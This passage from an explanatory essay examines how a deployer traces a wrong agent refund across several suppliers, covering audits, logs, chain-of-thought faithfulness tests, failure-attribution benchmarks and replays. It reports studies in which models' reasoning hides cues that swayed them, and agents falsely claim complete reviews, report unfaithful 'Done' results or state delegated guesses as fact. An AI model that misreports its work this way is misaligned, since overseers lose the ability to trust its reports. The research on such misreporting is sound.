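Hu and colleagues go further, arguing that a harm can arise from a run as a whole, so no audit of separate parts can reconstruct it. In the refund example, an auditor might find that D's agent detects fraud accurately, C's tool pays the amount requested and B's software delivers every message. All three would pass, but the fault could lie in using a fraud score as permission to pay, which none of the audits would cover.

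Slow changes are even harder to detect. Suppose each time E makes an exception for a late return, the control software stores a note, and each note makes the next exception slightly more likely. After six months the agent refunds most late returns, though no single run looks much worse than the one before. An auditor would have to compare runs over months, using records from every supplier whose part affected the trend.

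The evidence for this argument is mixed. Hu and colleagues cite a finding that over 90% of popular skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for add-ons to agents, fail security review. This seems to support auditing individual skills, since it suggests that reviewers can find many faults before anyone combines them. They also cite a more relevant finding, that individually valid skills can reduce task performance when an agent combines them, although poor performance is not the same as harm.

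Hu and colleagues ran preliminary experiments on four sets of benchmark tasks. Monitoring programs read the early part of a run and predicted whether it would fail, and the trained monitors did much better than chance. In a run from one set of web-browsing tasks, the estimated risk of failure was 0.51 at a badly aimed search about a quarter of the way through. The results show that the record of a run contains useful warnings. However, Hu and colleagues did not compare the monitors with audits of individual parts, and attributing the bad search to the skill's developer was their own interpretation.

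E could test the assembled system, which would probably catch the confusion between a fraud score and an approval, but the cost rises quickly with the number of components. Hu and colleagues want developers to check every combination of components that could be active together. Five components have 26 combinations of two or more, and 20 have over a million. They add that nobody in an open marketplace has much reason to pay for such tests, because one company bears the cost and everyone benefits. This argument is less convincing for E, because E loses 400 euros whenever the combination fails.

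### Why more suppliers need not mean less accountability

Records from separate companies can be checked against one another. If B's log contains "low risk" and D's contains "low risk, return period not checked", E learns that B's software dropped half of the reply. E could not make this comparison if one company kept the only log. A record of an exchange between two companies also survives unless both lose or falsify their logs, and signing the logs would make falsification easier to detect.

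This changes the arithmetic considerably. B's software takes part in every exchange in the refund, so B's log alone can cover all the messages. If B loses it, the other four suppliers' logs can still cover them together. With the same invented probability of 0.9 and the same independence, the chance that at least one copy of every message survives is

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.97.

The earlier figure of 0.59 applies when a record from inside every part is also needed. The messages alone would be enough for many questions, such as whether the 30-day rule was in the prompt and what D replied. They would not show how D's agent reached its score or any further agents it called.

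Using a single company does not guarantee a complete record of each decision either. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) describes a "fragmented trace problem" that can arise inside one organisation. The model software, the rule engine and the monitoring tools each produce their own logs, and no single log contains the whole decision. Governance frameworks prescribe what to record but do not define a data format.

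Good records don't ensure accountability either. Thompson notes that the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 interviewed hundreds of people and reviewed thousands of documents, then chose not to blame any individual. One of its chairs later explained that a list of culprits would have split the commission.

Thompson proposes dealing with the problem of many hands by deciding in advance who will be responsible for monitoring an organisation's structure and correcting its faults. If those overseers neglect the task, everyone knows whom to blame, even when many people contributed to the disaster. A contract can do something similar by making B responsible for the whole refund system. Regulators can also hold one party responsible. Nannini and colleagues report that the Dutch data protection authority warned in February 2026 that organisations deploying highly autonomous agents remain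 fully accountable for the resulting security and data protection risks. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, published a review of Cobbe and colleagues' article which notes that the problem of many hands had already prompted calls for strict liability, which requires no proof of fault.

Naming one party works best if that party has some power over the others. Thompson requires overseers to be independent and knowledgeable. B would meet neither condition if A could replace the model without warning and D could refuse to hand over its records. Cobbe and colleagues warn that if the law holds a company responsible for parts it cannot inspect, that company may just pretend to comply, while the company that controls those parts escapes any obligation. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes keeping the user responsible but also allocating responsibility to suppliers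 according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. This makes it important for E to negotiate notice of changes and access to logs before launch, when B and D still want its business. A small shop is unlikely to get the same concessions from A.

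## Experiments on whether an agent's explanation matches what caused its action

Even if E wins those concessions and holds every log from B, C and D, it still has to find out what led to the payment. The model can provide an explanation, either in the reasoning it writes before it acts or in its answer if someone asks afterwards. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it matches what actually caused the behaviour. Their experiments suggest that E should treat the model's explanation as a lead to check.

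### The trace, the written reasoning and the later account

People use "explanation" to mean the trace, the reasoning a model writes before acting, or the account it gives later, and each establishes something different.

The trace is good evidence of what happened, but not of which items in it influenced the agent's action. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested tool-using agents in ten combinations of model and control software, and found that they may still act when the experimenters withhold the decisive evidence. So even if a delivery date appears in E's trace before the payment, it may not have influenced the payment.

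A model writes its reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before it acts, and this reasoning becomes part of the text from which it produces the action. The reasoning can therefore influence the action, but only an experiment can show whether it did. Records of an agent's work may not even include the reasoning. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) found reasoning text in only 670 of 5,851 recorded programming sessions. The median length of that text was 40 characters, which suggests that most of it was a summary.

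The later account is a reconstruction. The model keeps nothing between calls, so it explains the refund from whatever transcript E puts in the prompt, and a different model could do much the same. The "confession" that the agent at the company PocketOS wrote is also a reconstruction.

### Planting a cue

The standard test of written reasoning has four steps:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
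2. Ask again with a cue that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours B.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the answer that the cue pointed to.
4. Count how often the written reasoning in those cases mentions the cue.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using questions from two standard exam sets and six kinds of cue. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that in their study the reasoning mentioned the cue in 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning. When further training made models exploit cues more often, the models still mentioned the cues less than 2% of the time.

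Young then tested 12 newer or comparable open-weight models. The cues changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning mentioned the cue in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and also depended on the cue. Models mentioned a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but they mentioned a claim that they had given the same answer before only 35.5% of the time. E's stored note resembles the second cue because it describes an earlier decision.

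Much of the apparent improvement since 2025 may come from differences in measurement. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost double the earlier figure for the same model. Young suggests that more explicit cues, a looser definition of "mention" and possible updates to the model explain the difference. Scoring the same 10,276 cases with another method raised the overall rate to 82.6%. Omissions are clearly common, but no single percentage describes how common they are.

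Which text E reads also matters. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found mentions of the cue in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. An employee at E who reads only the closing message to the customer could miss a factor that is explicit in the reasoning.

Another test deletes the reasoning one sentence at a time and checks whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applied it to 16 models on sentiment and arithmetic questions. In general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the sentences were necessary, while some models trained to reason depended much more on their written reasoning. An unnecessary sentence can still be true, since a model may have several sufficient reasons for an answer.

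### Tests on agents that act

An agent's reasoning may matter more because the agent has to keep track of a changing situation. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) describes agents that move log files, some of which are locked. In one set of cases, a file's lock status changed once before the decision. Without written reasoning, the model Qwen3-8B moved the file in 17 cases where it was now locked and 4 where it was now unlocked, so it seemed to follow the outdated status. With its own written reasoning, it moved the file in 4 locked cases and 37 unlocked ones. When the researchers replaced that reasoning with text that reached the opposite conclusion, the action tended to follow the new text.

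Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied a model moving through a small maze. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a direction. The preferred direction typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. Where the reasoning announced a choice, the preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens (words or parts of words). When they transplanted reasoning from other decisions, the forced choice followed it. The reasoning seems to steer the choice, but much of it comes after the choice has settled. A reason that appears just before the call to C's payment tool may therefore have played no part in the refund.

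*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) used poker to test whether agents carry out the decision they state and whether that decision follows from their stated reasons. Agents nearly always carried out the stated decision, with mismatch rates of 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. But in a third of Haiku's classifiable errors, the model gave reasonable estimates and the correct rule, then announced a decision that broke the rule. An instruction to apply the rule mechanically cut such cases from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

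The equivalent in E's system would be reasoning that gives the delivery date as 44 days ago, repeats the 30-day rule and then approves the refund because the customer is loyal. A reviewer could catch this before C pays. Having the agent state its decision in a fixed field helps. When Wang used a simple program to extract Haiku's decisions from free text, the apparent mismatch rose to 26.4%, mostly because the program extracted options that the model had mentioned but rejected.

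### Reports written after the work

The evidence on explanations agents give after acting comes mainly from programming agents. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing sets of files small enough to fit in a single prompt. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final response either claimed a full review or didn't disclose the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

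Similar errors also occur in ordinary work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In one session, the agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", although it had sent the finished code to the wrong place.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that reports mention only about 9% of an agent's actions, though any readable report has to be selective. Their more worrying finding is that when an agent departed from its plan, the sequence of actions in its report tended to resemble the plan more than what the agent actually did. The measure is coarse, with six types of action and about four claims per report. Still, if E's agent planned to check the return period and then skipped the check, its report may well include the check.

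E can check claims about *what* happened against the trace, and software can help. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a guide to common reporting errors, it found 87% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60% when they only asked it to look for unfaithful claims. Testing claims about *why* the agent acted requires an experiment.

### Why crediting parts of an input does not explain a run

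Before agents, researchers often explained a model's output by dividing credit for it among the parts of the input. A widely used method, SHAP, compares outputs with different combinations of parts present and averages how much each part adds. It can work for a single step of the refund. Take the earlier invented figures, in which the system pays 90 times in 100 with both the stored note and D's "low risk", and 20 times if either is missing. Assume that it also pays 20 times if both are missing. The note's credit is then

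½(0.2 − 0.2) + ½(0.9 − 0.2) = 0.35.

D's reply gets 0.35 as well, and the two add up to the full difference of 0.7.

This works because E can delete either text and still have a usable prompt. Zhu and colleagues point out that *n* parts have 2ⁿ combinations, most of which are meaningless when the parts depend on one another. For example, without the model there is no request for a fraud check, so D's contribution without the model has no sensible value. Crediting the text in one prompt also misses text that should have been there. If B's software dropped the 30-day rule, the rule isn't in the input at step 4 and can't receive credit, even though its absence caused the payment.

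Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, compared explanations for a classifier with explanations for agents. When the classifier sorted job advertisements, the ranking of important words stayed fairly stable under small changes (a correlation of 0.86, where 1 means an identical ranking). For agents, they had a language model read the traces of 50 airline customer-service tasks and mark problems. The model marked the agent as having lost track of the situation in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. SHAP could rank these problems by importance across all runs, but it couldn't locate the error in a particular run. The sample is small, and the percentages imply 19 failures, although the paper's summary of results lists 22. The percentages also show only a correlation, so they don't prove that losing track caused the failures.

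Chaduvula and colleagues propose a "Minimal Explanation Packet", which combines an explanation with the evidence for it and the results of checks on it. For the refund, the packet might contain the statement that the model treated "low risk" as an approval, the exact prompt at step 4, D's reply, and how often the refund was paid in replays without that reply. *Transparency in Agentic AI*, a survey by Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), also recommends the packet but leaves trials of it to future work. Zhu and colleagues suggest running such trials by building systems with known faults and measuring whether explanations help people predict, prevent and diagnose failures.

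### What disappears in a summary

Explanations become harder to test when one agent passes only a summary to another. Suppose the fraud check went like this (the details are invented):

1. D's agent makes nine tool calls. One of them, a search for an earlier payment dispute, fails.
2. D's model writes that the card and address match earlier orders, that it could not check the dispute and that return periods are outside its task.
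3. D's agent sends B's software two words, "low risk".
4. A's model writes that the checks have passed, and requests the payment.
5. When E asks later, the model answers that the refund met the shop's conditions.

The failed search and the limits of the check are missing from step 3 onward. At step 4, a judgement about fraud becomes a judgement about the whole refund, and by step 5 nothing indicates that D was involved. Yet A's written reasoning could pass a test of faithfulness, because it mentions the checks and replacing "low risk" with a blank reply would prevent most of the payments. E would learn that the refund depended on D's reply, but not what that reply was based on. E couldn't discover the failed search by questioning A's model further, because the model never received that information.

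Yang and colleagues describe a real case of this kind. A programming agent delegated the diagnosis of a sound problem to another agent, which suggested that one component *might* not be receiving audio. In its final report, the main agent stated as fact that the component carried no audio, although no test had isolated it as the cause. Smyth and colleagues found that requiring agents to delegate led them to open more files, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading. They also cite Anthropic's documentation, in which the company acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on other agents' claims without verifying them. Neither study measured how often a warning gets lost between two companies' agents.

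### Why imperfect reasoning can still help a reviewer

An explanation can omit a cause and still be informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that planted cues will become less useful as a test once better models stop falling for them. They ask instead whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. Their observer, another language model, sees one answer and predicts the answer to a slightly different question, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is

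(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, removes 30% of the errors. Across 18 models, the explanations removed between 11% and 37%. Replacing the explanations with the models' written reasoning led to the same conclusion. However, between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five observers. For instance, GPT-5.2 justified letting a car continue straight by citing a principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the experimenters swapped the pedestrians' genders. The experiments tested single decisions without tools, so the benefit for agents could be larger or smaller.

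Mayne and colleagues also found that a model's own explanations were more useful than those of other models, which suggests some form of self-knowledge. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to predict their own behaviour and each other's, and found no such advantage. The tasks and models differ too much for one result to refute the other.

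Researchers can test an explanation of a model's behavior by changing the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues give an example in which a model misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. They suspected that the names "max" and "min" were misleading it. When they renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error once in 30 attempts. A full investigation of this kind costs about one or two dollars. Three tools that read the model's internal activity didn't improve predictions of what such edits would do.

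*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that explanations of doubtful faithfulness can still support good decisions. This seems right when a mistake would do little harm. For example, if the written reasoning mentions "low risk", E's developers can run the test with D's reply removed, and they lose little if the lead is wrong. A reviewer can also stop a payment because the reasoning looks bad, though good-looking reasoning is a weaker reason to approve one. Anyone using the explanation to make D repay the 400 euros would need to run the test first.

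## Experiments on finding which agent and which step caused a failure

*Failure attribution* means identifying the agent and the step that caused a failed run. E has to suspect D's reply before it can test whether that reply caused the refund. The refund took only a few steps, so E could test them all, but a longer run may contain hundreds of steps by several agents, and an investigator needs to know where to start. Since 2025, researchers have been measuring how well language models can attribute failures from a log.

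### The decisive error

Most of this research uses a definition from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. Write a run as a sequence of actions τ = (a₁, ..., a_T), and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Take a failed run and replace the action at step t with a correct one. The earlier steps stay as they were, and the later ones change as a result. Call the new run τ⁽ᵗ⁾. Correcting step t rescues the run if

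Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0.

The *decisive error* is the earliest step whose correction rescues the run, t* = min{t : Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0}.

After correcting a step, Zhang and colleagues also adjust the later actions to be correct. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, instead let the run continue from the corrected step. This is a harder test, because an agent that receives the right delivery date may still ignore it. Because of sampling, the same correction may also lead to success in one continuation but not in the next.

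Suppose the refund went wrong because B's control software dropped the 30-day rule when it shortened the prompt. The outcomes in the last column are assumptions.

| Step | Who acts | What happens | Correction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B's software | Builds a prompt without the 30-day rule | Include the rule | The agent refuses: success |
| 2 | A's model | Requests the order record, which is accurate | None needed | No change |
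| 3 | D's agent | Returns "low risk" | Add "return period not checked" | The prompt still has no rule, so C pays: failure |
| 4 | A's model | Requests the payment | Refuse the refund | C doesn't pay: success |
| 5 | A's model | Tells the customer that the refund is on its way | Admit the mistake | The money has gone: failure |

Correcting either step 1 or step 4 makes the run succeed. Step 1 is the decisive error because it comes earlier, so the failure is attributed to B.

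*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the step that caused a failure differently, as the earliest step after which every feasible continuation fails. If A's model sometimes refuses late refunds even without the rule, the run can still succeed until step 4, so the failure is attributed to A's model. The paper also attributes a failure to a later component if that component was supposed to catch the mistake and missed it. If E had hired D to check return periods as well as fraud, the failure would be attributed to D at step 3. The same 400 euros can therefore be traced to B, A or D, depending on the definition and on what E asked D to do.

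### The first benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built a test set called Who&When from the failed runs of 127 agent systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of these systems, each for a particular question, and their logs have at most ten steps. People designed the other system, Magentic-One, which supplied 58 logs of up to 130 steps. All the questions required work such as browsing websites and reading files.

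Three experts labelled the 184 logs. They first divided the logs among themselves and recorded the agent and step at fault, the reason, and whether they were sure. They then discussed the uncertain cases until they all agreed, and checked one another's labels. This took about 84 hours in total. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. They did not rerun the systems to test what a correction would have done, so the labels are informed opinions.

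Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o look for the labelled agent and step in three ways:

- *All at once*: the model receives the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- *Step by step*: the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it classifies as a mistake.
- *Binary search*: the model picks the half of the log that contains the mistake, then half of that half, until one step remains.

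Reading the whole log at once found the responsible agent most often, with an average accuracy of 53.5%, while reading step by step was best at finding the faulty step, at only 14.2%. Part of the difference is that a run has fewer agents than steps. A random guess would find the right agent in 29% of the short logs and 12% of the long ones, and the right step in 19% and 4%, respectively. On the short logs, reading everything at once found the right step only 12.5% to 13.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. On the longest logs, the accuracy of all three methods was close to zero.

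The results look better if an approximate answer is enough. On the long logs, the all-at-once method picked a step within five steps of the labeled one 43% of the time. All three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures across the 58 Magentic-One logs. If E had a hundred wrong refunds, even an unreliable method might show which part to repair first, but it would be much less useful for proving who caused one particular refund.

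### Planting errors to get more labels

Expert labels are expensive. Researchers can instead use *fault injection*, planting an error in a run so that they already know which step is faulty. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues combined this with changing individual steps in failed runs and replaying them. They trained a small model, also called AgenTracer, on the resulting data, and it outscored Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on Who&When by up to 18.18%. Its feedback also improved the results of two existing agent systems by 4.8% to 14.2%, which is some evidence that its diagnoses were useful.

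Who&When Pro applies fault injection on a larger scale. According to *ReCast* (2026), the 12,326 failed runs in Who&When Pro were made by planting one error in each of many successful runs and keeping only those that then failed. The planted error therefore caused the failure. But planting errors can leave traces that make them easy to find without working out why the run failed.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found such traces in two of the agent systems in Who&When Pro. Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier on the words in the agent's reasoning. The classifier scored each step separately, so it could not check a claim against an earlier step, yet it found the planted error in 100% of runs from one system and 95.2% from the other. GPT-4.1 found the error in 58.8% of runs from the first system.

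In that system, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the planted error, so a rule that picks the last step with any reasoning was correct 99.7% of the time. Models trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps. Scores for models without that training fell by at most nine points.

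Planted errors may also differ from the errors agents make unaided. On another test set, a word-based classifier and GPT-4.1 both scored 50.3%, but the classifier found 65.7% of the planted errors and 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. The comparison doesn't fully separate the type of error from the type of task, because all the programming failures were planted and most of the failures in agent tasks were natural. Even so, a high score on planted errors is poor evidence that a method would work on E's refund, where nobody planted the error. The same caution applies to *CoEvo-RSI* (2026), which leaves out the single-agent runs in Who&When Pro because scores on them are already close to the maximum.

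A method can also pick the right step from its position alone. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) calls the position of the labelled step the main confound in this kind of test. A method should therefore have to beat both a random guess and a rule that always names the same position.

### What a complete trace adds

The Who&When logs record each agent's output but not the full prompt it received. In the refund example, such a log would leave out the shortened prompt. An investigator would see an accurate order record, a fraud score and then a request to pay, and would probably blame A's model at step 4.

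Chen and colleagues estimate that developers cannot reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from these logs. They collected 220 new failures from three agent systems and recorded the prompts, outputs, tool results and system configuration. Experts first labelled the failures independently. Their agreement was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and they then settled the uncertain cases together. Chen and colleagues then gave a model different parts of the record and let it look up details as needed:

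| What the model could use | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Everything except the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| The full trace | 66% | 30% |
| The full trace and the ability to rerun the system | 67% | 33% |

The inputs account for most of the improvement. This matters for E's contracts because a supplier that hands over only its agent's replies holds back the more informative half of the record. Rerunning the system improved step identification by only three points, but Chen and colleagues used reruns in a basic way, to check candidates the model had already picked.

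Even with the full trace, the model missed the labelled step in 70% of cases. Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One, where accuracy was 8% for errors in the first third of a run and 52% for errors in the last third. Early mistakes often involve a bad plan, whose effects appear only later. B's missing rule is a mistake of this kind.

### Scores in late 2026

Researchers have since tried to improve on simple prompting. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, have several evaluators check a first guess and then use their comments to train the model that made it. With a small Qwen model, this method found the right step in 38.1% of the short logs they tested. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, have a model draw a graph of which steps depended on which, then estimate how much each correction would help. Liao and colleagues start from the visible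 symptom, trace the information backwards and pick up to four possible causes. A model then judges which repair would have prevented the failure.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted newer models directly. The table gives step accuracy on Who&When.

| Method | Model | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|---|
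| Step by step (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) | GPT-4o | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| AgenTracer, as reported by Liao and colleagues | Its own small model | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| Dependency graph (Wang and colleagues) | DeepSeek-R1 | 53.2% | 22.4% |
| Dependency graph (Wang and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 47.6% | 24.1% |
| Backward tracing (Liao and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| Direct prompting (Zheng and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
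| Direct prompting (Zheng and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Direct prompting (Zheng and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |

Accuracy has roughly tripled or quadrupled since the first tests. Newer models with a plain prompt now do about as well as elaborate methods built on GPT-4o. The agent that caused a failure is still easier to identify than the step, and Claude Opus 5 identified the right agent in 82.1% of the long logs.

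The table's rows are only roughly comparable. Wang and colleagues' method uses the correct answer to the task, while Liao and colleagues' does not. Zheng and colleagues' percentages imply a test set of about 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so the difference between 35.7% and 39.3% on the long logs is a single log. Results also vary when other researchers rerun a method. Xia and colleagues ran AgenTracer's approach with four general-purpose models and got at most 11.9% on the short logs, compared with 37.3% in the table.

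Zheng and colleagues also found that models' internal activity contains more information about the faulty step than their answers do. For one small Qwen model, the best prompt reached 14.3% accuracy on the short logs, while a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity reached 47.6%. E can't use this technique if A offers its model only as an online service, because it requires access to the model's internals.

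### When several answers are defensible

All these scores are based on the assumption that each log has one correct answer. Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that a log often has several. In their example, one analyst expects an agent to search the web first and counts it as a mistake when the agent starts by writing code. Another analyst considers both approaches acceptable and places the failure at a later step.

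MP-Bench is a test set built from 289 logs to measure this. Three experts independently reviewed every log and marked each step they thought had led to the failure. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the marked steps. Two agreed on 27.8%, and a single expert marked the remaining 56.1%.

In and colleagues therefore replaced the single right answer with a ranking. The steps that most experts marked come first, and a model's ranking scores well if it puts these steps near the top. The usual formula for such a score, called normalised discounted cumulative gain, is

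nDCG = (Σ gᵣ / log₂(r + 1)) / (the same sum for the ideal ranking),

where gᵣ is the number of experts who marked the step that the model put in place r. Suppose three experts mark step 1 of the refund, two mark step 4 and one marks step 3. The ideal ranking is 1, 4, 3, which gives 3 + 2/1.585 + 1/2 = 4.76. A model that ranks them 4, 1, 3 gets 2 + 3/1.585 + 1/2 = 4.39. Its score is 4.39/4.76 = 0.92. If step 1 were the only correct answer, the same model's first choice would score zero.

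With this scoring, the models look much more capable. In and colleagues ran each model three times and combined its answers. Counting the top five places, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.58 on the long logs, compared with 0.24 for a random ranking. On the short logs, it scored 0.80, compared with 0.42. Combining models from different companies usually worked better. In and colleagues conclude that earlier results reflected restrictive benchmarks, and that models are good enough at the task.

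The argument is partly convincing, because it would be unfair to mark a model wrong for giving an answer that a competent expert also gave. *DeFA* (2026) likewise notes that some runs in Who&When Pro have more than one acceptable answer, and *ASCon* (2026) defines the right answer as a set of faulty agents, each with its own steps. Errors are also common in failed runs. *CatchBench* (2026) describes a collection called TRAIL, in which people found 841 errors in 148 runs, nearly six per run.

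But a score of 0.58 doesn't mean that a model is right 58% of the time, and it can't be compared with the accuracy figures above. In and colleagues also asked their experts a broader question. An expert who marks every harmful step will mark more steps than an expert who looks for the earliest decisive error, so some disagreement comes from the task. A step that only one expert marked may reflect a reasonable point of view or a mistake. Rerunning the system with that step corrected could help tell which, but MP-Bench relies on the experts' judgement.

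### Scoring a diagnosis by whether it works

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, avoid expert labels altogether. They built a simulated online shop in which an agent handles late deliveries, product recalls and damaged stock. A second model reads the log of a failed run, picks one step and proposes a replacement action. The simulator restores the shop to its state before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue. The score is

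(success rate with the new action) − (success rate with the agent's original action),

with five continuations for each. The subtraction matters because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second attempt without help.

Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failures, which averaged 66 steps each. Corrections from Grok 4.7 raised the success rate the most, by 51.3 percentage points. Those from Claude Haiku 5.5, which ran below its maximum reasoning effort, raised it the least, by 32.3 points. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

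One late-delivery case supports In and colleagues' point that a failure can have several causes. The agent's email to the customer was missing something. Seven models rewrote the email at step 43, and the run then succeeded five times out of five, compared with once out of five when the original email was repeated. Two other models had the agent look up a particular order at step 34, which raised the successes from none to three out of five. Under the usual definition, the earlier step would be a better candidate for the decisive error, although fixing the later one worked more often. Another model changed the refund amount at step 42, which reduced the successes from three to none.

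Agreement with other models was a poor guide to whether a repair worked. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step in 87% of cases, more often than any other model, but ranked eighth for repairs. This seems a good reason for E to prefer a tested repair to a vote among models. The test also needs an exact copy of the shop's earlier state, which a simulator can provide but E's live system may not.

### Cause and responsibility

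Zhang and colleagues call the agent that made the decisive error the "failure-responsible agent". Their test shows only that a different action would have changed the outcome, although "responsible" ordinarily suggests that someone should answer for the failure.

Suppose that in another run D's agent returns "low risk" for a stolen card because B's software sent it the details of a different order. D's agent accurately assessed the order it received. But if the log contains only the agents' outputs, its reply is the earliest step that E can correct, so D's agent appears to have made the decisive error. A log that also recorded inputs would let E trace the error to B's software, though B might have built that software to a specification that E wrote.

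E decided months before the run that its agent could pay 400 euros without approval. Failure attribution can't identify that decision, however accurate the method becomes, because it only covers the steps in the log. It will tend to direct attention to the suppliers whose parts acted during the run, and away from whoever decided what those parts were allowed to do.

Some failures don't come from the agent. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) collected 100 failed runs of agents that used tools through MCP, then removed 12 before labelling the faulty steps because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure. This is reasonable in a study of agents, but a deployer also needs to know what caused those 12 failures.

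The methods also contain judgements about who ought to have done what. Chen and colleagues blame a checker that misses a mistake it was supposed to catch. When several repairs seem to work, Liao and colleagues' method applies rules that distinguish, for example, the author of a bad plan from the agent that carried it out. These rules are sensible for engineers who want to know what to fix. In a dispute over money, however, each supplier would have a reason to prefer a rule that puts the blame on someone else, so E and its suppliers would have to agree on a rule beforehand.

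Attribution errors may also fall unevenly across agents. Xia and colleagues found that methods often attribute failures to agents that check or retrieve information late in a run, because earlier mistakes first become visible there. D sells a checking agent, so it could regularly be blamed for errors that B or E made.

Wang and colleagues present their method as a diagnostic tool and warn against using it to judge or assign accountability automatically. Who should answer for the refund also depends on what each company knew, controlled and had promised, and the law may allocate the loss differently.

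### From a researcher's log to a chain of companies

In most of these experiments, one research team ran the whole system, could read the entire log, and knew that the run had failed. E might not notice a wrong refund for weeks and would then have to collect the records from B, C and D.

Chen and colleagues' test with outputs only is the closest of these experiments to E's position, but it removed the inputs of every agent. In a real chain, E might have B's complete log, D's replies without its reasoning, and nothing from a company that D uses. None of the experiments measured accuracy on a log with one company's part missing, and none included suppliers who might edit or withhold records that would count against them.

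The tasks are narrow as well. Who&When and MP-Bench consist mostly of questions with a known answer, whereas people may disagree about whether a refund was a mistake. Canale and Soulis used a simulated shop, which is closer to E's business, but it had only one agent and its tools behaved the same way each time. They also kept only failures that the agent repeated in at least two of three fresh attempts and rarely escaped when it restarted partway through, which would exclude a refund that goes wrong once in fifty runs.

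## Experiments on repeating an agent's run

Suppose that about once in every 50 runs, E's system pays a refund it should refuse. If E runs the customer's message another 50 times, the chance of seeing no wrong payment is 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36. So if E sees none, E can't tell whether a supplier has fixed the fault or the fault just didn't occur in those runs. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) describe the same difficulty for agents in general, noting that developers may not know whether a failed run comes from a real defect, random sampling or a temporary condition in the system's environment.

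### Why the same message can lead to a different run

A model produces text one token at a time. For each position it computes a score for every possible token, and a sampling routine turns the scores into probabilities and draws one. A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. The probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T),

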